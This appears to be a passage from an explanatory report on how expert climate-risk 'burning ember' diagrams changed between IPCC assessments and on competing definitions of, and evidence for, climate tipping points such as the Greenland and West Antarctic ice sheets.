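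Smith and colleagues, who were mostly the chapter's authors, published the updated diagram in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2009. The IPCC had reviewed and approved only the written judgements. The diagram was the group's own, and it also drew on research published after the 2007 report. The second entry in the series, which records the largest change, therefore lacks the IPCC review and approval that the other four have.

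### Evidence, criteria and authors

Smith and colleagues gave four reasons for moving the colours to lower temperatures. Scientists had observed more harm from warming that had already happened. They were more confident about how likely damaging events were at each temperature. They could identify more precisely which groups and regions would suffer most. Evidence was also growing that even modest warming could commit the world to very large impacts over several centuries.

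Some of this evidence was about people's vulnerability. The European heatwave of 2003 killed tens of thousands of people in rich countries, and Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed an American city. No study had attributed Katrina to climate change, but both disasters showed that wealthy societies coped less well with extreme weather than experts had assumed. An expert could reasonably move the colours to lower temperatures for that reason alone, without expecting more heatwaves or hurricanes.

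For large-scale singular events, the new evidence was mostly physical. In the 2009 diagram, the red started at 2.5°C above 1990 because that was the middle of the 1–4°C range in which the Greenland ice sheet would probably melt at least in part. The Fifth Assessment added evidence that ice sheets had shrunk when the world was no more than 2°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, during the last interglacial (a warm period before the most recent ice age). The 2018 report added signs of instability in West Antarctica and of a slowdown in the Atlantic's overturning circulation.

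The criteria changed as well. In 2001, white meant no impact or a virtually neutral one. The Fifth Assessment introduced the rule that scientists must be able to attribute impacts to climate change before a bar turns yellow. Attribution is difficult for storms and floods, which also happen without climate change, and Zommers and colleagues think the new rule probably helped push the extreme-weather ember upwards. The definition of red also became stricter, from harm that was more widespread "and/or" more severe in 2009 to harm that is both severe and widespread. Changes like these should raise the temperature at which a bar changes colour, so they can't explain why most bars moved down.

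Changes to the temperature record explain very little of the movement between the Fifth and Sixth Assessments. Scientists revised their estimate of past warming, which would shift the older embers by 0.08°C, but several transitions in the reasons for concern moved by about 1°C. The IPCC attributed those moves to new evidence.

The effect of changing authors is harder to measure. Only two of the nineteen people who wrote the 2007 chapter had worked on the 2001 one. There was more continuity in the journal article, whose first author, Joel Smith, had also led the 2001 chapter. But the authors and the available studies changed at the same time, so comparing the assessments alone cannot show how much each change affected the assessed risks.

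Mahony's interviews show how much the 2001 diagram could depend on who took part in making it. Large-scale discontinuities became a reason for concern largely because one of the authors worked on tipping points. An early draft coloured the bar for aggregate impacts blue for the first degree or two of warming, because some studies, including those of an economist on the team, found that slight warming would bring net gains. Work by another economist, William Nordhaus, found losses even from slight warming, and the team eventually removed the blue. One participant, who had assumed that nobody would take the diagram seriously, recalled that after long arguments "we changed things to a bit more red than we actually had agreed on".

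Others on the team gave a different account, describing the 2001 colours as extremely conservative. But if he is right, the 2001 diagram was redder than the judgements behind it warranted, and expert opinion moved further between 2001 and 2009 than the two diagrams show.

Zommers and colleagues conclude that advances in science and a broader literature explain most of the differences between reports, though they note that a full analysis of the causes was beyond the scope of their review. The evidence mostly supports their conclusion. The known changes in criteria would have moved the assessed risks in the opposite direction, and the ember that moved furthest is also the one whose new evidence is easiest to identify.

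### Underestimation, detection or standards

The downward drift has at least three possible explanations. The early experts may have underestimated the risk. Scientists may have become better at detecting harm that was always going to occur at those temperatures. Or experts may now call an amount of harm "high" that they would once have called "moderate".

Most of the revisions lowered the transitions, which suggests that earlier assessments underestimated the risk. If the estimates had been unbiased, new evidence should have raised them about as often as it lowered them. *Assessing "Dangerous Climate Change"* (2013) describes the early ember-based estimates of dangerous warming as probably too conservative. *A simple climate change model for the concerned public* suggests that scientists have a motive to err in this direction, because underestimating does less harm to their reputations than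 overestimating. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large any bias was.

The direction of the revisions is also weaker evidence than it looks. There have been only four revisions, and in each one a single team assessed all five embers from the same body of research, so these are not twenty independent results. Gaps in the evidence can also push the revisions in one direction. One member of the 2001 team pointed to parts of the diagram where the team had few data points or none. If experts leave a bar pale wherever nobody has yet documented harm, later research will mostly darken it, even if no expert is biased.

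Coral reefs allow something closer to a direct test of the early judgements. The 2001 diagram put the start of high risk for unique and threatened systems at about 1.6°C above the pre-industrial level, but the mass die-off on the Great Barrier Reef came at about 0.9°C. The 2001 judgement therefore seems to have been too optimistic for reefs. The ice sheets cannot yet be checked in this way because they may take centuries to respond.

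In 2009, the start of red moved down on all five bars. Better detection mainly affects the change from white to yellow, so detection alone should have moved that transition down and left the start of red roughly where it was. Better detection can still have contributed, because damage observed at low temperatures gives experts a reason to expect worse damage with less warming.

To test whether standards shifted, researchers could write brief descriptions of harm, such as a number of people short of water or a share of species lost, without mentioning temperature, and ask experts from different assessments to colour each one. If the later experts chose darker colours for the same harm, standards had shifted. The land report's numerical criteria would make such comparisons easier from 2019 onwards, but the 2001 team left no such criteria.

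A second experiment could separate the effect of evidence from that of authors and criteria. Two groups of today's experts would apply the same rules, one using only the studies available in 2001 and the other using the current literature. If the first group put the colours about where the 2001 team did, new evidence would account for most of the drift. If it put them much lower, either the 2001 team had been cautious or standards had changed since. Hindsight would be a problem for the first group, because its members would know what has happened to the reefs since 2001.

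The first ember for an AI risk would be based on a short record, as the 2001 diagram was, and later teams would probably move its colours too. They could work out why the colours had moved only if the first team had kept its list of studies, each expert's separate estimates and the exact meaning of each colour. They would also need the original capability scale, because a later change to the scale could move a threshold by itself, just as measuring warming from 1990 instead of from pre-industrial levels lowers every climate threshold by 0.6°C.

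## What a tipping point is and whether it is well defined

The ember for large-scale singular events moved further than any other after 2001, and it depends heavily on tipping points such as those of ice sheets. Mathematicians can define a tipping point exactly in a simple equation, but climate scientists disagree about how well the idea fits a real ice sheet or ocean current, and some prefer other terms.

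### An equation with two stable states

A common teaching example is

dx/dt = λ + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, such as the strength of an ocean current, and dx/dt is how fast it changes. λ (lambda) is the driver, an outside push such as warming. The numbers have no units and do not describe any real place.

The term x amplifies change because it pushes the state away from zero, and pushes harder the further away the state is. The term −x³ opposes change and is the larger of the two when the state is far from zero.

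The system rests wherever the right-hand side equals zero. When λ is 0, that happens at −1, 0 and 1. The states at −1 and 1 are stable, so the system returns to them after a small nudge. The state at 0 is unstable, like a ball balanced on a hilltop between two valleys, and any nudge sends the system down to −1 or 1. The table shows how these resting states move as λ changes.

| λ | Lower stable state | Unstable state | Upper stable state |
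|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1.16 | None | None |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 1.15 |
| 0.4 | None | None | 1.16 |

Suppose the system starts in the lower state and λ slowly rises. At first x increases only a little, while the unstable state moves down toward the lower one. When the two states meet, both disappear. The resting condition is λ = x³ − x, and the states meet where x³ − x peaks for negative x. Its slope, 3x² − 1, is zero there, so x = −1/√3, or about −0.58, and λ ≈ 0.385. Beyond this value of λ, only the upper state remains, and x climbs to about 1.15.

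In mathematics, a bifurcation is a value at which a system's behaviour changes in kind. In a fold bifurcation, the type that occurs here, a stable and an unstable state meet and vanish. Researchers call the resulting jump bifurcation-induced tipping.

Lowering λ back to 0.38 does not undo the jump, because the upper state still exists there. Even at λ = 0 the system stays at 1, although it started at −1. It drops back only when λ falls below −0.385, where the upper state vanishes. Reversing the jump therefore requires pushing the driver back well past the original threshold, an effect called hysteresis.

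Shallow lakes behave similarly. When fertiliser washes into a clear lake, algae can cloud the water and kill the plants on the bottom, and the dead algae then feed further growth. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) reports that clearing the water again usually requires cutting nutrients far below the level that made it murky.

### Loop gain

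The lower state disappears because the amplifying term becomes too strong for the opposing one. Loop gain, written g, measures this. It is the further change that one unit of change produces after passing once round a feedback loop. If g is 0.5, one unit of change produces another 0.5, which produces 0.25, and so on. The sum is

total change = initial change / (1 − g)

A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the initial change, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At a gain of 1, each round of feedback is as large as the last, so the change sustains itself and the formula gives no finite answer.

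In the equation above, the loop gain is the strength of the amplifying term divided by that of the opposing term, or 1/(3x²). In the lower state, it rises from 0.33 when λ is 0 to 0.54 when λ is 0.3 and 0.84 when λ is 0.38. It reaches 1 at x = −1/√3, where the lower state vanishes. The same small rise in λ moves the state about ten times as far when λ is 0.38 as when it is 0.

A gain above 1 does not have to last. As x climbs towards the upper state, the opposing term grows again and the gain falls, reaching 0.25 at x = 1.15. The runaway phase ends in a new resting state. The same arithmetic applies to any feedback loop, including one in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

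Most amplifying feedbacks in the climate never reach a gain of 1. They increase warming or melting, but the change stops growing soon after the driver does.

### Noise and speed

Random fluctuations can tip a system before its driver reaches the threshold, which is called noise-induced tipping. At λ = 0.3, the lower stable state is at −0.79 and the unstable state is at −0.34. A random knock of more than 0.45 would carry the system past the unstable state, and it would then move to the upper state by itself. At λ = 0 the knock would have to exceed 1, while at λ = 0.38 a knock of 0.11 would be enough. Tipping therefore becomes more likely as λ approaches 0.385, but there is no single value at which it must happen. In the climate, the knocks come from weather and other natural fluctuations.

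Tipping can also be rate-induced, meaning that the driver changes too quickly for the system to keep up with its moving resting state. The system in the equation above cannot tip this way. Even if λ jumped instantly from 0 to 0.3, it would still be at −1, below the new unstable state at −0.34.

In *To tip or not to tip* (2026), Reyk Börner and Henk Dijkstra of Utrecht University use a slightly more complicated equation, in which the system can collapse before the driver reaches its threshold if the driver rises too quickly. In the version they chose for this case, the threshold is 1. When the driver is at 0, the system rests at x = 3, and the unstable state that separates it from collapse is at x = 1. When the driver is at 0.7, that boundary is at 3.55, above the old resting place, so the system has to climb to avoid collapse. In two runs, the driver rose from 0 to 0.7 and stopped there.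 When the rise took 200 units of time, the system climbed quickly enough to stay above the boundary. When it took about 143 units, the boundary overtook the system, which collapsed to zero.

The effect also seems to occur in a detailed climate model. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north and returns cold water at depth. The salt helps keep the circulation going, so a weaker current brings less salt and weakens further. Börner and Dijkstra analysed simulations that all start from the same state. The circulation survives when carbon dioxide rises by 0.5 parts per million each year but collapses when it rises by 2.5.

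These distinctions affect whether anyone could see tipping coming. Near a fold bifurcation, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, and researchers look for this slowing as an early warning. Abrams and colleagues point out that neither noise-induced nor rate-induced tipping produces this slowing.

### Why a brief overshoot may do no harm

A system takes time to tip after it crosses a threshold. If λ rises to 0.4, the lower state no longer exists, but the system moves slowly through the place where it used to be. At x = −0.58 its speed is only 0.015 per unit of time, about a fourteenth of what it would be there at λ = 0.6. If λ falls back to 0.3 before x has passed −0.34, the system returns to the lower state.

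How far a system can overshoot its threshold without tipping depends on how quickly it responds. In 2019 Paul Ritchie and two co-authors derived an inverse-square law for small overshoots near a fold bifurcation. Under this law, a system that can just withstand an overshoot of a given size could withstand one about four times as large if it lasted half as long.

*Climate tipping is not instantaneous* (Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox, 2025) applies this reasoning to published estimates of thresholds and timescales. If warming settled at 2°C, between four and seven parts of the climate system would most likely tip eventually. If it peaked at 2°C and stayed above 1.5°C for only 100 years, the likely number would fall to between two and four. Possibly none would tip if warming peaked below 2.5°C and stayed above 1.5°C for less than 30 years. Coral reefs respond quickly and have little margin for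 overshoot, while the Greenland ice sheet did not tip in the calculation until the overshoot had lasted more than 10,000 years.

The 30-year result uses only the central estimate for each threshold and timescale, so it is much less certain than it sounds. Ritchie and colleagues also assume that every element has a fold bifurcation and that no element affects another. But the general point holds for any slow system: passing a threshold and tipping are different events, which may be centuries apart.

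### Three definitions

In *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* (2008), Timothy Lenton and his colleagues defined a tipping point for climate science as a critical threshold at which a tiny perturbation "can qualitatively alter the state or development of a system". They listed nine candidate tipping elements, including the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and Arctic summer sea ice.

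The IPCC's Sixth Assessment uses a looser definition, "a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganizes, often abruptly and/or irreversibly". Because of the word "often", this covers changes that are neither abrupt nor irreversible, and it includes no test for whether a system has reorganised.

*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, including Lenton, 2022) builds on the 2008 definition but emphasises the mechanism. It defines a tipping point as occurring when change in part of the climate system becomes self-perpetuating beyond a warming threshold and leads to significant, widespread impacts.

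| Definition | Core requirement | Speed | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenton and colleagues (2008) | A tiny push changes the system's future in kind | The change may take up to about 1,000 years | Reversible cases count |
| IPCC Sixth Assessment | The system reorganises beyond a critical threshold | Often abrupt | Often irreversible |
| Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) | Change sustains itself beyond a warming threshold | The change may take up to about 10,000 years | Reversible cases count |

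Which parts of the climate system count as tipping elements depends on the definition. Some researchers require abrupt change, which excludes ice sheets because they take centuries or longer to melt. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment uses "abrupt" to mean substantially faster than the recent past in one chapter and within a few decades in another. Armstrong McKay and colleagues also object that the IPCC lists irreversible ocean warming alongside possible tipping points, even though the warming has no clear critical threshold.

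Ocean warming shows why irreversibility is a poor test for a tipping point. Börner and Dijkstra note that even a linear system, which cannot have a tipping point, may seem irreversible if it has enough inertia. Deep water that has taken centuries to warm will stay warm long after the air above it cools. On a graph, its warming and cooling would follow different paths and look like hysteresis, although the water has only one equilibrium for each level of warming.

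Armstrong McKay and colleagues also use the term "threshold-free" for feedbacks that amplify change without ever sustaining it. These include cases in which many small places tip at different temperatures, such as scattered deposits of frozen methane under the sea. Each deposit may have its own sharp threshold, but the total release grows roughly in proportion to warming.

The definition requires widespread impacts, so whether an ice sheet counts as a tipping element depends partly on what people care about. A system qualifies if tipping it would change how the whole Earth system works, affect more than about 100 million people, or destroy something of great value in itself. Börner and Dijkstra prefer to leave relevance out of the definition.

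It is also unclear whether the term means a threshold or an event. The 2008 definition describes a threshold. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) distinguishes the two by calling the crossing of a tipping point a "tipping event". But many researchers now use "tipping point" for the transition itself, and even the 2022 definition describes it as something that occurs. Someone who finds a sudden drop in a record of ocean currents may call the date of the drop the tipping point, although the system may have passed its threshold decades earlier.

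### Arctic summer sea ice

Summer sea ice was one of the first candidates for a tipping point, and the reasoning seemed sound. Ice reflects sunlight that dark water would absorb, so melting causes warming, which causes more melting. The ice has also shrunk faster since the 1990s than earlier IPCC reports projected.

Whether Arctic sea ice has a tipping point depends on how strongly warming and ice loss reinforce each other. Abrams and colleagues cite observations suggesting that 1°C of Arctic warming removes about 2.5 million km² of sea ice and that the darker surface then adds 0.3–0.5°C. If those figures describe one pass round this loop, the gain (the warming added per degree in each pass) is 0.3–0.5, and 1°C of initial warming grows to roughly 1.4–2°C. If they already include every later pass, the gain is lower. In both cases it is well below 1, the level at which the loop would sustain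 itself.

Armstrong McKay and colleagues also report that Arctic summer sea ice has declined linearly with cumulative carbon emissions, and that heat loss from the ocean partly offsets the extra absorbed sunlight. In climate models, ice-free Septembers are occasional above 1.5°C of global warming, common beyond 2°C and permanent at around 3°C. This sequence shows no sign of a level of warming beyond which the ice would keep disappearing after temperatures stopped rising. Armstrong McKay and colleagues therefore reclassified summer sea ice from a tipping element to a threshold-free feedback. They kept Arctic winter sea ice as a tipping element because it collapses abruptly in some models at much higher temperatures.

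The loss of summer ice is just as serious under the new label, since polar bears that need ice in September are harmed even if the ice declines in proportion to emissions. But a proportional decline changes the prospect of stopping the loss, because each tonne of carbon dioxide that people avoid emitting should save some ice.

### The case against the term

The fullest criticism comes from Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*. Robert Kopp is a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and one of his nine co-authors, Michael Oppenheimer, has worked on several of the IPCC's ember diagrams. Kopp and his co-authors accept that the changes called tipping points are important and worth studying, but they object to grouping them under one name and doubt that the name moves people to act.

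They argue, in part, that the term combines traits that often occur separately. Malcolm Gladwell's popular book *The Tipping Point* (2000), which made the phrase famous, describes changes that are both abrupt and self-sustaining. The loss of an ice sheet amplifies itself and is irreversible, but it isn't abrupt on a human timescale. They write that the loss of summer sea ice seems to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying, yet reviews of tipping points often include it.

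They go slightly too far in that last example by treating the ice's straight-line decline as a sign that it does not amplify its own loss. A feedback loop with a steady gain of 0.4 also gives a straight line, only a steeper one than there would be without the feedback. The ice does amplify its own loss, but not enough for the loss to continue on its own. Their main complaint still holds, since readers cannot tell these cases apart from the term "tipping point".

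The term "tipping point" has gained meanings as researchers have applied it more widely. Kopp and colleagues list uses of it for social cohesion, the price of clean energy and food waste, and they doubt that one framework can explain all of these and ocean currents too. They compare the term to "sustainability", which people in many fields use in different ways. In the 1950s and 1970s, Morton Grodzins and Thomas Schelling described American neighbourhoods that "tipped" from mostly white to mostly Black once the non-white share passed some level. This was the original example of a tipping point, and later data have cast doubt even on that model.

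Kopp and colleagues also object that the word "point" suggests one exact value, when the 2022 review put the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation between 1.4 and 8.0°C, with low confidence. People also confuse thresholds in nature with limits that governments have negotiated. Kopp and colleagues cite interviews and surveys from 2017 in which this confusion was common among participants in the climate negotiations, and they found many references to "the 1.5°C tipping point". The review's title may have added to the confusion, since it names 1.5°C although the review identified nothing physically special about that temperature. If the world passes 1.5°C and nothing dramatic follows, people may trust scientists less.

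Gerrit Lohmann, a climate scientist at the Alfred Wegener Institute in Germany, also says in Helmholtz Klima's *Tipping points* that systems can tip sooner or later depending on weather, random variation and internal feedbacks. He prefers to speak of "critical ranges". Burning-ember diagrams already show each risk transition over a range of temperatures.

The deepest objection is that a threshold may not exist at all. In *Stochastic bifurcation of the North Atlantic circulation*, Romanou and colleagues (2023) ran a climate model from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies under a middling emissions scenario. Kopp and colleagues report that the circulation collapsed in some runs and not in others, although the greenhouse gases were identical. If a threshold existed and scientists merely didn't know where it was, all the runs should have behaved the same way, and more research should narrow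 the range. Kopp and colleagues conclude that the Atlantic circulation may well be a tipping element with more than one possible state, but that it has no tipping point definable by outside forcing alone.

If we add random noise to the equation at the start of this section, hold λ at 0.3 and run it many times, some runs will tip within a given period and others will not, even though the fold bifurcation is at 0.385 in all of them. Different outcomes therefore do not prove that there is no threshold. More importantly for a government, they do prove that even someone who knew the threshold exactly could not be sure whether the system would tip, and could at most give a probability at each level of warming.

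Kopp and colleagues recommend that researchers state separately whether a change is abrupt, whether it is irreversible and whether a feedback drives it. For the most worrying cases, they suggest the term "unknown-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes, or "potential surprises" when speaking to the public. They choose "unknown" because the IPCC has used "low-likelihood" for some outcomes whose probability is deeply uncertain, which may reassure readers.

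### Lenton's answer

Lenton told Grist that the paper misrepresented the work he and his colleagues had done to clarify the term. He said that tipping points are well established in both climate and social systems, and that the paper could leave readers with the false impression that they don't exist. In his experience, the phrase helps people understand the risk. Kopp was addressing a different question, how to describe the dangers rather than whether to discuss them, when he told Grist, "It's a choice to use that framing."

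Lenton's complaint has some basis. By 2022 he and his co-authors had stopped requiring abrupt change, separated self-sustaining feedbacks from weaker ones and removed summer sea ice from the list. These changes address much of the bundling, at least for researchers who adopt the 2022 definition. But when Lenton says that tipping points are real, he is rebutting a claim that Kopp and colleagues do not make, and he does not discuss the model runs that diverge under identical forcing.

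### Three properties and a tipping surface

A fuller reply came in 2026 from Abrams and colleagues, a group of 30 researchers that again includes Lenton. They require three properties:

- amplifying feedback with a loop gain of at least 1
- threshold behaviour, in which a small extra push brings a large change in the system
- persistence, meaning that the system does not return by itself when the driver falls back to its earlier level

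A change that lacks one of these may still be important, but they do not count it as tipping in the strict sense. Smartphone adoption does not count because it had no sharp threshold, even though people bought smartphones partly because others had them and then became locked in. Steady global warming does not count because it does not sustain itself. Summer sea ice has the feedback but may lack the threshold and the persistence.

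This is a good answer to the objection that the term now covers everything, because it gives researchers grounds for leaving cases out. It is a weaker answer to the objection about bundling, because the three properties still come as a package and each is a matter of degree. Persistence, for example, ranges from an ice sheet that would take millennia to regrow to a messaging app that people could leave if they all agreed to move. Abrams and colleagues offer questions for judging a case, covering the evidence for a threshold and the persistence of the change, but they give no cut-off for either, so two careful researchers could still disagree about a case such as electric cars.

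On false precision, Abrams and colleagues concede that a single threshold is usually too simple. Most systems have several drivers, so the threshold is what they call a tipping surface. Suppose λ in the equation is the sum of two pressures on a forest, warming and tree-felling. The forest tips when λ reaches 0.385. With warming at 0.1, the forest can withstand 0.285 of felling, and with warming at 0.3, only 0.085. The threshold is a line on a graph with one pressure on each axis. With three drivers it is a surface, and with n drivers it has n − 1 dimensions.

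People often quote 40% deforestation as the Amazon's threshold. Abrams and colleagues argue that the threshold depends on temperature, rainfall, carbon dioxide and fire. The forest might survive losing half its trees in some conditions, but might collapse after losing a fifth in others. A country that cannot stop global warming can therefore still reduce the danger by protecting its forest.

The surface explains why threshold estimates may differ between studies that assume different conditions. It does not make the threshold easier to find, because researchers now have to map a whole surface instead of finding one number. It also does not explain why some of the Atlantic runs tipped and others did not, since they all had the same greenhouse gases and were therefore in the same place relative to the surface. Noise-induced tipping, which Abrams and colleagues include among their mechanisms,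 does explain this. But if noise can tip a system on the safe side of the surface, the surface no longer separates safe conditions from dangerous ones.

This is awkward for a risk chart because an ember has only one axis. A tipping surface plotted against temperature alone becomes a band whose width depends on what the experts assume about the other variables.

### A test for tipping events

Börner and Dijkstra instead define the tipping event, not the threshold. They define it as a persistent nonlinear transition driven by a self-amplifying feedback. The transition need not be abrupt or irreversible. Their definition also doesn't depend on whether the system has several resting states, which is often impossible to determine for a real system.

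Their test compares a record with the predictions of a system that cannot tip. The simplest such system is

m dx/dt = −(x − x*) + βF(t)

Here F(t) is the driver at time t, x* is the resting state when the driver is zero, β is how strongly the system responds, and m is its inertia. A system like this follows its driver in proportion, after a delay. Researchers fit it to the record and measure the gap between prediction and observation. They may call the change a tipping event if it meets four conditions:

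- Before the transition, the linear model fits the record.
- During the transition, the gap grows.
- Afterwards, the old model keeps failing, but a version with a new resting state fits for at least as long as the transition lasted.
- Researchers can attribute the gap to a feedback that amplifies change on the same timescale.

Börner and Dijkstra tried the test on simulations of the Atlantic circulation. Under moderate emissions, the circulation weakened and recovered, and a linear model that could oscillate described it fairly well. Under high emissions, the same linear model underestimated the weakening by more than 5 million cubic metres of water per second, in a circulation that started at roughly 17 million. Earlier work on the climate model they used had traced such a collapse to the salt feedback, so they counted the high-emissions case as tipping.

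This definition answers the objection about identical forcing. If two runs with the same greenhouse gases end differently, one contains a tipping event and the other does not, which is not a contradiction. The definition also avoids false precision about thresholds because it does not require one. It avoids bundling because a tipping event may be fast or slow, and reversible or irreversible.

This definition does not always agree with the three-property definition, partly because the two define "persistent" differently. Abrams and colleagues call a change persistent if it remains after the driver returns to its earlier level, whereas Börner and Dijkstra require only that it last as long as the transition did. A system that responded very steeply to warming and reversed just as steeply on cooling could meet the second criterion but not the first. The definitions probably agree on summer sea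 ice, because a decline that stays in proportion to emissions leaves no growing gap to explain.

The journal published two referees' comments on the June 2026 draft of *To tip or not to tip*. One referee, with a background in bifurcation theory, called it "absolutely excellent" and asked for no specific changes. The other thought the definition clear and much needed but had doubts about the test. To this referee, if a transition takes five to ten years, another five to ten years of data seems too little to show that the system has settled into a new regime. The referee also thought the draft had little on how to prove that a feedback caused the change in a complex system, where nobody can see the landscape of hills and valleys.

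The same referee's most damaging comment was about the choice of linear model. In the simulation where carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, a linear model that oscillated over decades wrongly indicated tipping. Börner and Dijkstra then used one that oscillated over centuries, and it classified all four of their simulations correctly. But they could tell the first model was wrong only because they already knew the circulation had not tipped. The referee asked whether the test could classify a case whose outcome was unknown. One way to find out would be to choose the linear model using half of a large set of simulations and then apply it, unchanged, to the other half. The journal has since published a revised version of the paper.

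Even a perfect version of the test would work only in retrospect, as Börner and Dijkstra acknowledge. If an ice sheet took 2,000 years to collapse, researchers would have to observe it for another 2,000 years to confirm that it had tipped. Governments deciding how much warming to allow need at least a rough estimate of the threshold beforehand, which researchers have to get from past climates, computer models and the signs they can see today.

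## The evidence for where climate thresholds lie

Nobody has watched a modern ice sheet pass its threshold and collapse, so researchers have to estimate where the thresholds lie. They use evidence from past warm periods, present-day measurements, computer models and the judgment of specialists who have weighed all three.

Lenton and his colleagues published the first widely used list of climate tipping elements in 2008. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's summary, *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system*, they drew on a workshop of 36 climate scientists in Berlin, a survey of 52 experts and a literature review. Their nine elements were Arctic summer sea ice, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic circulation, El Niño, the Indian monsoon, the West African monsoon with the vegetation of the Sahel, the Amazon rainforest and the northern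 (boreal) forest. In 2022, Armstrong McKay and colleagues revised the list to sixteen elements, keeping six of the original nine and dropping Arctic summer sea ice, El Niño and the Indian monsoon.

### Greenland

As the surface of the Greenland ice sheet melts, it sinks into warmer air at lower altitude and melts faster. The threshold is the warming at which this loop can keep going by itself.

Past climates suggest that the threshold for losing the Greenland ice sheet is not far above today's temperature. Armstrong McKay and colleagues cite evidence that the ice sheet probably collapsed about 400,000 years ago, during a long period when the world was more than 1.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. This is strong evidence that the ice cannot survive such warmth indefinitely, but it doesn't show the temperature at which the loss became self-sustaining. Other records show that ice covered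 the whole island only when warming was below about 0.3–0.5°C. That figure isn't the threshold for losing the ice, because an existing ice sheet can survive at temperatures too warm for it to have grown in the first place, an effect called hysteresis.

Satellites and field measurements show Greenland losing ice at an accelerating rate. Stronger warming would speed up the loss whether or not the ice had passed a threshold, so the acceleration alone cannot show whether it has.

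Researchers can test the threshold directly in models by holding the temperature steady for thousands of simulated years and seeing whether the ice recovers. Three modelling studies put the threshold at about 1.6°C (range 0.8–3.2°C), 1.5°C and 2.7°C. A fourth, which let the ice and the atmosphere affect each other, found no threshold for collapse. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment found limited evidence for irreversible loss below 3°C, although even in the fourth study's model, part of the loss became irreversible at roughly 2–2.5°C.

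One possible reason for the disagreement is that Greenland has several thresholds. In *Predicting tipping points* (2026), Johannes Lohmann, a physicist at the University of Copenhagen, describes simulations with four alternative stable states, including some in which only the northern or only the southern ice survives. Southern Greenland is closer to melting but receives far more snow, so one half could lose its ice without the other. Lohmann acknowledges that the intermediate states could be artefacts of coarse models. If they are real, a single threshold figure for Greenland combines several separate events.

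### West Antarctica

The West Antarctic evidence depends more on direct observation, especially of the grounding line, where a glacier lifts off the sea bed and begins to float. The line's retreat can sustain itself once it reaches ground that slopes down inland. Armstrong McKay and colleagues report that the grounding line at Thwaites Glacier was about 30 km from the ridge beyond which this could happen, and was retreating by about 1 km a year. At that rate it would reach the ridge in about three decades, though glaciers seldom retreat at a constant rate.

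Some models suggest that the West Antarctic ice sheet is already retreating irreversibly at the present level of ocean warming, and that losing Thwaites Glacier could destabilise much of the sheet. In one model, part of the sheet collapses when warming stays at 1°C.

Past sea levels are harder to interpret because a shoreline shows the total rise but not which ice sheet supplied the water. In the warm period 400,000 years ago, the sea stood 6–13 metres higher than today, with global warming of 1.1–2.1°C. Greenland's ice could raise the sea by about 7 metres and West Antarctica's by about 5. Greenland alone could account for the lower end of the range, but the upper end would need both.

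The 2008 estimate of West Antarctica's threshold was 3.5–5.5°C when converted to warming since pre-industrial times. The 2022 estimate was 1–3°C, with 1.5°C as the best estimate. The two ranges do not overlap, which is a reason for caution about any such range.

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Exeter and the British Antarctic Survey warned that parts of the Amundsen Sea region, including the neighbouring Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers, may have passed a tipping point. Zhang (2026) reports in *报告：极地部分冰盖或已越过气候临界点*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the researchers think the same may be true of Greenland. Armstrong McKay and colleagues had already written in 2022 that they could not rule this out for either ice sheet.

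### Asking experts for probabilities

*Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey of 52 scientists, conducted by interactive computer questionnaire between October 2005 and April 2006. The scientists chose the systems they knew about and rated their own expertise. Forty-three gave probabilities for at least one of five events: a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation, the melting of Greenland, the disintegration of West Antarctica, a dieback of the Amazon and a shift towards more persistent El Niño conditions. The rest declined, some because they thought the evidence was too poor to give meaningful probabilities.

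Kriegler and colleagues asked about three levels of warming by 2200. Because a slow change might finish long after 2200, they asked whether warming would trigger it, meaning start it or make its start inevitable.

Each expert gave a lower and an upper probability, which can be read as prices for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens. An expert who answers "0.2 to 0.7" would buy the bet for up to 20 cents, sell it for 70 cents or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. Someone with no idea can answer "0 to 1". Many answers were close to that, and a third of all the intervals covered at least half the scale.

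For Greenland, some experts gave upper probabilities of 0.9 even for the lowest level of warming. For the highest level, most gave lower probabilities of at least 0.5, though one thought people could probably still avert the melting in 2200 however warm it became. Opinions on West Antarctica varied widely. The experts were relying on observations and theory because no ice-sheet model could yet estimate how likely the West Antarctic ice sheet was to disintegrate, as the IPCC noted in 2007, the year after the survey ended.

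The researchers then calculated the chance of triggering at least one of the five events, first giving every expert equal weight. They then repeated the calculation with weights that could vary between zero and double the equal share, always choosing the weights that gave the lowest chance.

| Warming above the level of 2000 | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, varying weights | Share of answers with a lower probability of zero |
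|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2°C | 0.10 | 0 | 71% |
| 2–4°C | 0.36 | 0.16 | 33% |
| Above 4°C | 0.69 | 0.56 | 10% |

To compare these temperatures with those in the rest of this section, add about 0.6°C.

The survey's best-known results, 0.16 and 0.56, are easy to misread. The first is a lower bound on the probability that at least one element would tip, and the corresponding upper bound was close to 1. PIK's own announcement, *The odds of tipping* (2009), presented the 0.16 figure as a "one in six chance". The survey supports the conclusion that these experts, taken together, did not regard such events as remote.

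The experts had volunteered, so people worried about tipping points may have been more likely to take part. Asking about a specific disaster can also make it seem more probable. Kriegler and colleagues focused on the lower bounds partly for this reason, since an expert who doubted an event could enter zero. The survey is also old, and one of its five events, the El Niño shift, is no longer listed as a likely tipping element.

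### The 2022 estimates

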